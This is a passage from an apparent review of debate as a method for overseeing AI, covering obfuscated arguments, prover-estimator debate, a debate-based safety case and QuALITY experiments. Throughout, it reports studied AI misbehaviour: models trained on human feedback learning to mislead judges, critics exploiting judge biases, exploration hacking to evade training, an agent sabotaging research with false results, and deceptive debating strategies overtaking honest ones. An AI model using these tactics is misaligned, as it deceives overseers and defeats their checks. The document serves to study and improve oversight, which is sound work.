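There is a serious dispute over how much this experiment shows about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens during training. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the story, so they had no way to check whether an answer was right. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer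 correctly.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they went back to shortened stories but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings. They also accept the general worry that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people.

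*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of their critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose because people with limited time can't check long texts either. They add that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short. The critics also found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

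The two sets of results are compatible. Training produced persuasion when the model could not find the truth and the reward could not check it, and correct answers when both had the full story. Debate is meant for cases in between, where the model can find the truth but the judge can't check it alone. Neither experiment tested these cases with an opponent who could quote the passages the judge was missing.

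### Long arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An opponent can only point out flaws it can find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports this problem in debates on physics questions between human debaters with human judges.

They first found several simpler tricks and changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. For AI debaters, their solution was to save a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which has no record of the debate after that point.

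Another problem arose when debaters stated probabilities. Suppose the honest player gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, which is the right estimate, and the dishonest player says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest player wins 98% of the time. Maximising wins would therefore teach players to exaggerate, even with a judge who makes no mistakes. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a score that is highest on average when a player gives the honest estimate.

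Researchers studying debate found no solution to what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain only a few wrong steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

The simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are extremely hard to find. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She argues that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X other than itself. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are. If he objects anyway, Alice splits each range in two and makes the same claim about every part. After 20 rounds of splitting, she has made about a million claims, of which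 at most two are false. Even if the judge could check one of them, it would almost certainly be true.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half contained the mistake, because the theory assumed he had as much computation as he needed. Without that much computation, he can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Alice can say the same about his proof that the quick test works, and the two complaints look alike to the judge.

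Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little, whereas a mistake in his own proof would be much easier to find. They were more worried about the physics questions, where they could construct false arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones.

A general recipe for defending a false answer is to support it with a claim that is about 50% likely to be true, and then to support that claim in the same way. The logical version shows why the flaw is hard to find. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, so nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The debater can then split each of these claims with a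 new uncertain statement, which gives four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false.

The judge can't distrust all long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. An expert may know an answer from experience but need dozens of steps to justify it to a layperson. In the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same difficulty for AI systems, where a model's own computation may be short but the version people can follow is far too long for the model to write out.

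As a result, Barnes and Christiano think a judge can trust a long argument only in special cases, such as when it is short enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. In complexity theory terms, debaters with limited computation let the judge answer only questions in the class MA, instead of PSPACE. MA contains the questions that a judge using random numbers can settle by checking a proof of manageable length. A single AI could supply such a proof, so in this worst case the opponent adds very little. Prover-estimator debate is a later attempt to solve the problem under additional assumptions.

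It is unclear how often training would produce obfuscated arguments. People constructed the examples, Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and their experiments used no trained models.

### What the opponent needs in order to expose a trick

One can reply here, as to Yudkowsky's objection, that an opponent would expose the trick. The models that Wen and colleagues trained could invent evidence freely because they had no opponent to contradict them. In the illustration with truth and style, a false side with 2 units of style lowers the true side's chance of winning to 27%. If the true side can get the judge to disregard the style, its chance returns to 73%.

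An opponent can expose a trick only if it finds the trick and the judge believes its explanation. Obfuscated arguments prevent the opponent from finding it. Kenton and colleagues tested how hard it is to learn to convince a judge of the truth. They kept the proposer's model fixed and used known answers to train a critic in two ways. When they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying the proposer's answers as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic that can recognise the truth may therefore still have trouble convincing the judge of it. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or too reluctant to change its mind.

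Exposing tricks also has to win more debates than using them. In the illustration, the true side can return to 73% by adding 2 units of style, without explaining anything to the judge. Misleading the judge is also useful in more debates. If the proposer is right 75% of the time, a critic who only raises real flaws can win at most 25% of debates. In the other 75%, the critic can win only if the judge makes a mistake, so training rewards the critic for causing one.

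In early training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic began writing much longer responses and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. They stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think judge hacking is probably the default outcome without such restrictions. But a short critique leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake to a judge who would not have noticed it alone.

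## The case for debate under stated limits on the judge's errors

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute accept that judges make systematic errors and that players may learn to exploit them. They argue that debate could still work if developers can put a limit on these errors and choose rules under which a lie can't win as long as the errors stay within that limit.

### Four claims in a safety case

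Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and continues this training while the agent is in use. The argument rests on four claims, which depend on self-play and on the judge to different degrees:

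| Claim | Depends on self-play | Depends on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought both players close to their best possible strategies. | Yes | No |
| 2. When both players play this well, the agent is rarely wrong. | No | Yes |
| 3. The agent's error rate stays low while it is in use. | Yes | Yes |
| 4. So few errors can't cause serious harm. | No | No |

Players could come close to their best strategies even with a terrible judge, by becoming very good at misleading it. The difficulty is getting self-play to find those strategies. Training may stop at a point where small changes no longer help, even though a very different strategy would. A model might also avoid high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. To detect it, Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping the proposer fixed and training the critic further. If the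 proposer's reward barely falls, the proposer probably wasn't holding back. The attack on the Go program KataGo was a similar test, which KataGo failed. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to reliably rule out exploration hacking.

Whether good play leads to right answers depends on the judge and the rules. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process, wholly impractical to run, in which a judge considers every possible line of argument. Debate has to give the same answers as this process, and the process has to be mostly right. They expect the judge's random errors to average out over training, so they only need to limit the systematic ones. Because a model stands in for people during training, they have to limit both people's errors about the truth and the model's errors about what people would say.

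Developers could measure people's errors in trial debates on questions with known answers, but nobody knows how low the error rate needs to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure.

The claim about harm depends mainly on the setting. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows in one run. This reasoning fails wherever a single mistake could be catastrophic. They conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

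### A critic who can overwrite some answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes building the limit on human error into the game. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. The critic may therefore change people's answers to any set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total. If both players have unlimited computation, the proposer can win only with an argument that survives every such set of changes.

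Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.2%, so people get at most two of them wrong and the critic may overwrite two answers. The proposer says that a factory polluted a river and gives five supporting claims, such as that the factory used the chemical and that levels of it rose just downstream. The judge answers one question about each claim.

- If the conclusion needs all five claims, the critic overwrites one answer and wins, even if all five claims are true.
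- If any three claims are enough and the judge accepts all five, the critic can remove only two, so the proposer wins.
- If three are needed but only two are true, the judge might wrongly accept two more. The critic corrects both mistakes and wins.

The rule protects against false conclusions because the critic is always allowed to overwrite the set of answers that the judge actually gets wrong. However, some true conclusions also lose. For example, if all five claims are true but the judge wrongly rejects one, the critic can overwrite the answers on two others, which leaves only two accepted. The proposer could guarantee a win despite two wrong rejections and two overwritten answers by using nine true claims, any five of which are enough to support the conclusion.

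The critic also has to know which answers are wrong. Irving is less sure what happens when the players have limited computation, because the critic can then correct only sets of errors it can describe efficiently.

Another practical problem is that the list of overwritten answers would be far too long to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of the critic at the start of the debate, much as Barnes and Christiano did to stop debaters from changing what they meant. When a question comes up, the saved copy decides whether to overwrite the answer, without any memory of earlier questions. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions shows whether it overwrites too many. But the critic would have to plan for the whole debate before it begins, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

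### Which questions the error rate covers

A judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the ones that trained debaters put to them. Suppose people are wrong about 10 of 1,000 ordinary questions, an error rate of 1%. If debaters learn to make 80% of their debates depend on those ten questions, the judge will be wrong in 80% of debates. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't make debate safe.

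Developers could instead count the judge's errors on questions taken from the debates themselves. But these questions change as the players learn, so an error rate measured early in training may soon be out of date. If the rate rises to 80%, the critic would need permission to overwrite 80% of the answers, which would let it defeat almost any argument.

They could also count the errors and the overwritten answers among ordinary questions. The critic could then correct all ten wrong answers, no matter how often they came up, but it could just as well overwrite ten correct answers that an honest argument depends on.

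Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, described an extreme version of this problem in a comment on Irving's post. Suppose the players disagree about whether a program ever stops running, and the judge can answer any such question correctly. If ε is measured over questions about all possible programs, only a tiny fraction of them are relevant to this one. The critic can overwrite the judge's answers to all the relevant questions, so the proposer will struggle to win unless it can prove the answer without the judge. Dai wasn't sure how relevant this example is to real debates, and Irving's reply didn't discuss it.

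Dai mainly asked how anyone could measure ε when there would often be no correct answers to check the judge's answers against. Irving gave two options. Sometimes a team of experts with plenty of time can give more accurate answers, and comparing the judge's answers with theirs would provide some evidence about ε if developers know which questions to test. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It finds the highest error rate at which the system can still make progress, but people's actual error rate could be higher.

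Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation produces especially predictable mistakes. This is a serious problem for assuming a single fixed error rate ε, because the debaters may be able to raise it themselves.

### Juries and the cost of checking

Asking several people the same question can lower the error rate if they make mistakes independently. If each person is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right 90% of the time, and among seven, 97%. But if everyone is wrong about the same 20% of questions, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, however many people vote.

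Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) discuss this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which calls for solutions but doesn't prove that juries would work. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they predict that shared biases will survive a majority vote and that larger juries won't help. They leave open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether to combine people with AI models. They also consider it crucial that a jury is reliable on the worst claims debaters can present, not just on average.

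A jury of seven takes seven times as much human work as a single judge, so it is practical only if each debate requires few human judgements. The theorem about how little a judge needs to read is encouraging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, from the input and the debate together, for the honest side always to be able to win.

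Suppose a circuit of m logic gates can compute the answer, and the players disagree about the output of one gate. The judge reads the gate's number (log₂ m bits), its claimed output (1 bit) and its two inputs (2 bits), for a total of log₂ m + 3 bits.

They also prove that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ n of them, because when a judge reads k bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, at most 2ᵏ different bits could ever affect the verdict. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read helps little.

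These results limit how much the judge has to check, but they assume that the players have unlimited computation and that the judge never makes a mistake. In the example, a whole jury could examine the disputed gate with little effort, but the verdict would depend entirely on that one gate, which the players had chosen. Irving's rule instead requires an argument that still holds if people are wrong about a few of its parts. The most efficient debates may therefore be the most sensitive to a mistake that all the jurors share.

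### Prover-estimator debate

Obfuscated arguments can defeat debate even if the judge is always right, because the critic knows that an argument contains a mistake but can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses this by having the critic estimate probabilities instead of pointing to a mistake. The proposer, now called the prover, has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. The critic is now called the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

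1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims. It also says whether the estimator's probability for the whole claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The protocol compares these with the earlier probability. For example, the estimator might have given the whole claim 50%, but now give 90% to each of two independent subclaims that together establish it. This implies 81% for the whole claim. A prover that said "too low" gains 0.31 on average, before scaling, and the estimator loses the same amount. A prover that said "too high" loses 0.31.
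5. The prover picks one of the subclaims, and the next round repeats steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability with a human judgement of one small claim.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start that depends on the probability the estimator assigns to the prover's answer. A good estimator can keep the prover's other gains close to zero, so the prover does best by giving true answers.

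Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, all of which the conclusion needs. Exactly one is false, and neither player can tell which. The estimator doesn't have to find it. It can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the next round reveals whether one subclaim is true, a prover that says 90% was too low gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so it gains nothing on average.

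A dishonest estimator can use the same probabilities to defeat an honest prover. If all ten subclaims are true, the estimator can still claim that exactly one is false and give each of them 90%. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so the prover gains very little by exposing the error. This trick is much harder in the pollution example, where any three of the five claims are enough. To deny the conclusion, the estimator has to say that at least three claims are false, so it must give at least one true claim a probability of 40% or less, an error of at least 60 points.

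The protocol handles this by requiring stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρp whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most p. The value of ρ is 10 for the argument that needs all ten subclaims, and 5/3 for the pollution argument when all five claims are true. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that exposing a lie late in the debate makes up for the prover's earlier losses.

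The main theorem gives a guarantee to each side:

- If the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable, it can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. This holds against any estimator, however much computation it uses.
- For every prover strategy, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, as long as the prover uses few subclaims at a time, because the cost grows exponentially with their number.

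The second guarantee doesn't require stability. An unstable argument for a true answer may lose, but a prover can't gain by using unstable arguments for false answers. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one wrong step can invalidate them. The paper therefore suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for less exact subclaims.

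Stability also affects how quickly the players can learn. Suppose a debate has five levels and each claim has ten subclaims. A critic in ordinary debate who picks subclaims at random would find a single hidden mistake in about one debate in 100,000. With ρ = 2, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 32 debates to produce a useful signal.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in how an earlier version of the theorem defined stability. The theorem still assumes that human judgements in the last round are correct, so it doesn't solve the problem of systematic error. The paper leaves that problem to future protocols, and it isn't clear whether Irving's overwriting rule would work with players of limited computation.

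Showing the judge only one small claim creates another loophole. Buhl and colleagues point out that a prover could use the same word with different meanings in different subclaims, and the judge might never see the inconsistency.

### An attempt to train the players

The theorem proves that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice.

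Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play the game. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on passages of several thousand words. The prover and the estimator began as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter model. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and checked each final claim several times.

Training lasted up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned in every round from the judge's verdicts on subclaims. Its penalty was (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave and y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. The prover learned every fifth round through reinforcement learning, with rewards for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

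Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its penalty fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model. Larger models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate, the subclaims were barely relevant to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

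Guan and Hou think these problems made each other worse. Incoherent subclaims made verdicts unreliable, which made it harder for the estimator to learn good probabilities. This gave the prover a weaker signal about which probabilities to challenge. They conclude that a game can reward honesty in equilibrium without training reaching that equilibrium, and they consider this a structural problem rather than a result of using small models.

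The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. Even the largest model was small by 2026 standards, and it trained for only 120 rounds over four days. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou's summary mentions agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, so it probably had not learned to exploit anything. The estimator also learned directly from verdicts on subclaims, whereas in the original game it learns from winning and losing against the prover.

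For future attempts, Guan and Hou recommend first making the judge's verdicts consistent, then training the estimator alone on well-formed subclaims. The two players would then learn together, with the estimator learning faster so that it can keep up with the prover.

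## Does training debaters to win make verdicts more accurate?

Most attempts to improve debaters have used a simpler game than prover-estimator debate. Two copies of a model defend rival answers, and a judge reads the whole exchange and picks an answer. Researchers then check whether the judge is right more often as the debaters get better at winning. If the debaters mainly learn to exploit the judge, the judge's accuracy should fall.

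### A story that the judge can't read

The best-known experiments from 2023 to 2025 used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of several thousand words, many of them science-fiction stories. Only the debaters can read the text. This information asymmetry stands in for the gap between an expert AI and a person who can't check its work. Researchers reduce each question to two options, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. Each debater is assigned one option to defend.

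Debaters can quote the story, and a program marks every quotation that matches the text. The researchers tell the judge to trust only marked quotations, so a debater can quote out of context but will struggle to pass off an invented quotation. In an example from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the question is why a family is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a character's plan to build a community and have many children. The other says they hope to make money, and quotes the grandfather talking about a hundred million dollars. The judge has to work out which quotation answers the question.

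In these experiments, researchers measure how good a debater is at winning by calculating Elo ratings from a tournament against other debaters. They measure how useful its debates are separately, by having it argue against a copy of itself and counting how often the judge picks the correct answer. The two copies are equally skilled, so the judge can't simply follow the stronger debater.

### Training the debater and the judge together

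The AI company Anthropic trained debaters this way in 2023, using versions of its model Claude 2. Each debater gave a single speech without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. A judge model scored each answer, and each debater's reward was the score of its own answer minus the score of the other. If the judge scored the two answers 3 and 1, the debaters received +2 and −2.

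The judge was learning too, unlike in most later experiments. Anthropic trained it to predict the correct answers to 1,586 questions and tested it on 500 others. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on the new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions and the possible answers stayed at around 67%, so the debates contained useful information.

The debaters also became better at winning, but this made little difference to accuracy. The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% is an average over debaters of all strengths, so it shows the effect of training the judge. Each version of the judge was about as accurate with strong pairs of debaters as with weak ones. Anthropic suspected that the models of the time weren't capable enough for an effect to appear. Arnesen and colleagues describe this as the only earlier attempt to train debaters for oversight, and say it did not make the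 judge significantly more accurate.

### Choosing the most persuasive argument

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided the first clear link between debaters' skill and the accuracy of verdicts, though it involved very little training and mostly used best-of-N sampling. Its strongest debater, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of the model, without access to the story being debated, then picked the version most likely to convince a judge. This selection did not require knowing the correct answers.

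One experiment compared 20 debaters, built from four models with different values of N in best-of-N sampling or with a step in which the model revised its argument after criticism. The better a debater did in the tournament, the more accurate the judge was when two copies of it debated each other. Stronger debaters were more persuasive on both sides, but their advantage was larger when they defended the correct answer. When consultants argued unopposed, the judge was less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

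Using the strongest debater, Khan and colleagues then compared how often judges were right with different kinds of help:

| Help for the judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

When GPT-4-Turbo could read the story, it was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore recovered well over half of the accuracy the model judge lost by not having the text.

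The main human test collected 953 judgements from 21 people on 47 questions. People were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds. Their confidence did help predict whether they were right, though. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence left answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right.

Khan and colleagues also read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. Inattention by the judge contributed to 25%. In consultancies, judges usually erred because they couldn't get a consultant defending the wrong answer to reveal the passages that contradicted it. These errors fit the idea that a capable opponent makes up for a judge's ignorance, and suggest that better debaters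 could have raised accuracy further.

Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. It is unclear whether the gain came from correcting the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

### How hard best-of-16 pushes on the judge

These results are encouraging, but Khan and colleagues had partly protected the judge from exploitation. In earlier tests, GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, and debaters who wrote 300 words got higher ratings than those who wrote 100. The researchers therefore rejected any argument longer than 150 words. They also showed the judge each debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because the order sometimes changed its verdict.

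Best-of-N is also a weak form of optimisation, since it can only choose from what the model already writes. Suppose one in 10,000 of the model's arguments uses a trick that fools the judge. Only about one in 600 sets of 16 arguments would contain the trick, so it would hardly affect the results. In reinforcement learning, a winning trick becomes more likely each time the model uses it, so the model can end up using it in every debate.

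People and models may also find different things persuasive. Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker debaters with human judges, with each debater arguing against a copy of itself. As expected, people were less accurate than with the strongest debater. But their accuracy was very similar for the two weaker debaters, even though the model judges had rated one far above the other. Training debaters to convince a model judge may therefore not make them equally good at convincing people.

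Most of the debating models had also been trained to be honest and helpful, and they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer. This could explain some of the advantage of defending the truth. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

### When the judge lacks skill instead of information

Future AI systems may know things that people can't look up, or reason in ways they can't follow. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore used three tasks with a text hidden from the judge and added others in which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model. The added tasks covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images.

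On the hidden-text tasks, debate again helped all but the weakest judge. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, it helped much less. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and the benefit depended on the judge:

- GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate with a debate than when it answered alone.
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
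- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, also did better alone.

Debate still beat consultancy on these tasks, but consultancy is an easier baseline to beat. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so listening to it could leave a judge less accurate than they would be alone.

The link between skill and accuracy was also weaker than Khan and colleagues had found. Choosing the best of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating without making the judge significantly more accurate, and extra rounds of debate didn't improve accuracy either. Kenton's team called both results mildly negative signs for training. They suggested that the judges were at a disadvantage because developers train models much more to answer questions than to judge debates.

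Newer models do better on such tasks. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code and logic problems and found that it beat the comparison methods once the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability. One successful pair was Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge.

### Self-play against a fixed judge

Arnesen and colleagues also used QuALITY, but updated the debater's weights through self-play while keeping the judge fixed. Their debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 adapted to read long stories. They first trained it to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained it to win.

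The researchers first corrected the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which was overconfident and tended to agree with whoever was talking to it. Julian Michael, one of the researchers, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments was "way too exploitable by consultancy", because it accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If half the consultants defend wrong answers, a judge that always accepts their answers is right half the time. Part of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore have come from an unusually gullible judge.

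Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, and its stated confidence was closer to how often it was right. Calibration mattered because the judge's confidence also served as the reward.

They trained the debater with a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method takes two outputs for the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the other, while keeping the model close to its starting point. In their version, each round of training works as follows:

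1. Two copies of the model debate, and each speaks twice. Whenever the copy chosen for training speaks, it writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each. This produces four complete debates.
2. The judge reads all four and states its confidence in the trained copy's answer. A speech's reward r is the average confidence over the debates that follow from it.
3. Two speeches written at the same point form a pair, so each set of four debates contains three pairs.
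4. Training adjusts the model's preference between the two speeches to match a target that depends on how far apart their rewards are.

For speeches with rewards r₀ and r₁, the target probability of preferring the first is

P = σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)),

where σ is the logistic function and γ is 7 for debate. If one speech leads to an average confidence of 0.8 and the other to 0.6, the target is about 80%. Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better, so it would treat this pair the same as one with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1.

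The model's own preference is

P_θ = σ(β[log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))]).

Here π(y) is the probability the model being trained assigns to speech y, π_ref(y) is the probability the starting model assigned to it, and β, set to 0.5, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. Training brings P_θ closer to P, and a small extra term directly raises the probability of the better speech. The method never uses the correct answer to the question.

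The team collected 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, trained the model, then used the new model to collect the same number again. The final debater won 67% of its debates against an average opponent from the tournament, compared with 31% for the model that had only imitated transcripts. On 433 questions outside the training set, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the final debater than with the imitation-only model.

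The four-point gain is modest, about 17 of the 433 questions, and it comes from a single training run. But it is direct evidence that self-play with a fallible judge can improve verdicts. The judge never learned from these debaters' speeches, and the debaters received no reward for helping it find the truth. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) later used the same code as the starting point for its experiments.

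### What the opponent contributed

To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant to convince the judge unopposed. They then tested its arguments in three ways. The accuracies are averages over models from different stages of training:

| Method | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One argument, for either answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | One argument for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
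| Double consultancy | Both arguments together, written without knowledge of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both arguments together, with replies | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate therefore come from hearing both sides and comparing them directly, and at most two come from replying to the other side. In a separate test, debates with one speech per side, which left no chance to reply, were as accurate as debates with two. The models accused each other of misreading quotations, but there was little sign that this influenced the judge.

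This fits poorly with the original argument for debate, in which the opponent's main job is to refute lies. The replies may have been too weak to matter, or the judge may have ignored them.

However, having an opponent seemed to influence what the models learned. By the end of training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as the imitator had. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this varied a lot, and almost all the quotes in its second speech repeated those in its first. The judge became more likely to believe the consultant, but its verdicts didn't become more accurate.

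The difference also showed when the team used another judge, an untrained GPT-4o. The debaters who won most often with the original judge also won most often with the new one, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned what worked on one judge, while the debaters had learned something more general.

Quoting more passages can help a judge who can't read the story, so the gain in accuracy may show only that self-play taught the debaters to share more evidence, not that it taught them to reason better or expose mistakes. The debater was also a much smaller model than the judge and knew more only because it had the story. A more capable debater might have found weaknesses in the judge that this one couldn't.

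### Rewarding persuasion or correct verdicts

If researchers know the right answers, they could reward debaters for correct verdicts instead of for winning. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared the two goals by improving the instructions that told the model how to argue, without changing its weights.

The experiment started with 35 short instructions for debaters in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One told the debater to use statistics, and another told it to lie. Debaters following these instructions competed in tournaments on QuALITY questions. In each of 20 generations, the worse half of each family was removed and a language model wrote variations on the rest. The exception was a family for deliberately bad arguments, which kept its worst members as a check. In the persuasion condition,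 an instruction did well if its debater won. In the truth condition, the two opposing debaters counted as a team and did well if the judge chose the correct answer.

The researchers then compared accuracy on the questions used during this process with accuracy on new ones. In 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, accuracy fell less on new questions when the goal was persuasion rather than truth, by up to 13.94 percentage points. The truth goal often gave higher accuracy on the original questions, but the persuasion goal frequently matched or beat it on new ones. One exception was a 32-billion-parameter model with 100 questions, where accuracy fell slightly less with the truth goal.

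One possible explanation is that a team can raise its score by learning what works for particular questions, whereas a competitor needs arguments that work against many opponents. But some of the largest differences came from tests with only three questions, where a single verdict changes accuracy by 33 percentage points. The comparison is also between two ways of choosing instructions, so the results may not hold for training a model's weights.

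In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, logical strategies did best for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only goal, because it can encourage deception. Other short experiments may also miss such a shift, since tricks might take longer to find than improvements to honest arguments.

### Arguing for an answer the model would reject

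In all of these experiments, "lying" meant defending the answer that the researchers knew to be wrong. But a model that had misread the story might defend that answer sincerely. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate lying from honest error by first finding out what the models believed.

One study used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and counted a model as believing an answer if it gave the same one when the question was repeated and reworded. This left 145 questions on which all four models were consistent. The models then debated both sides, with a weaker model as the judge. All four were more persuasive when defending what they believed.

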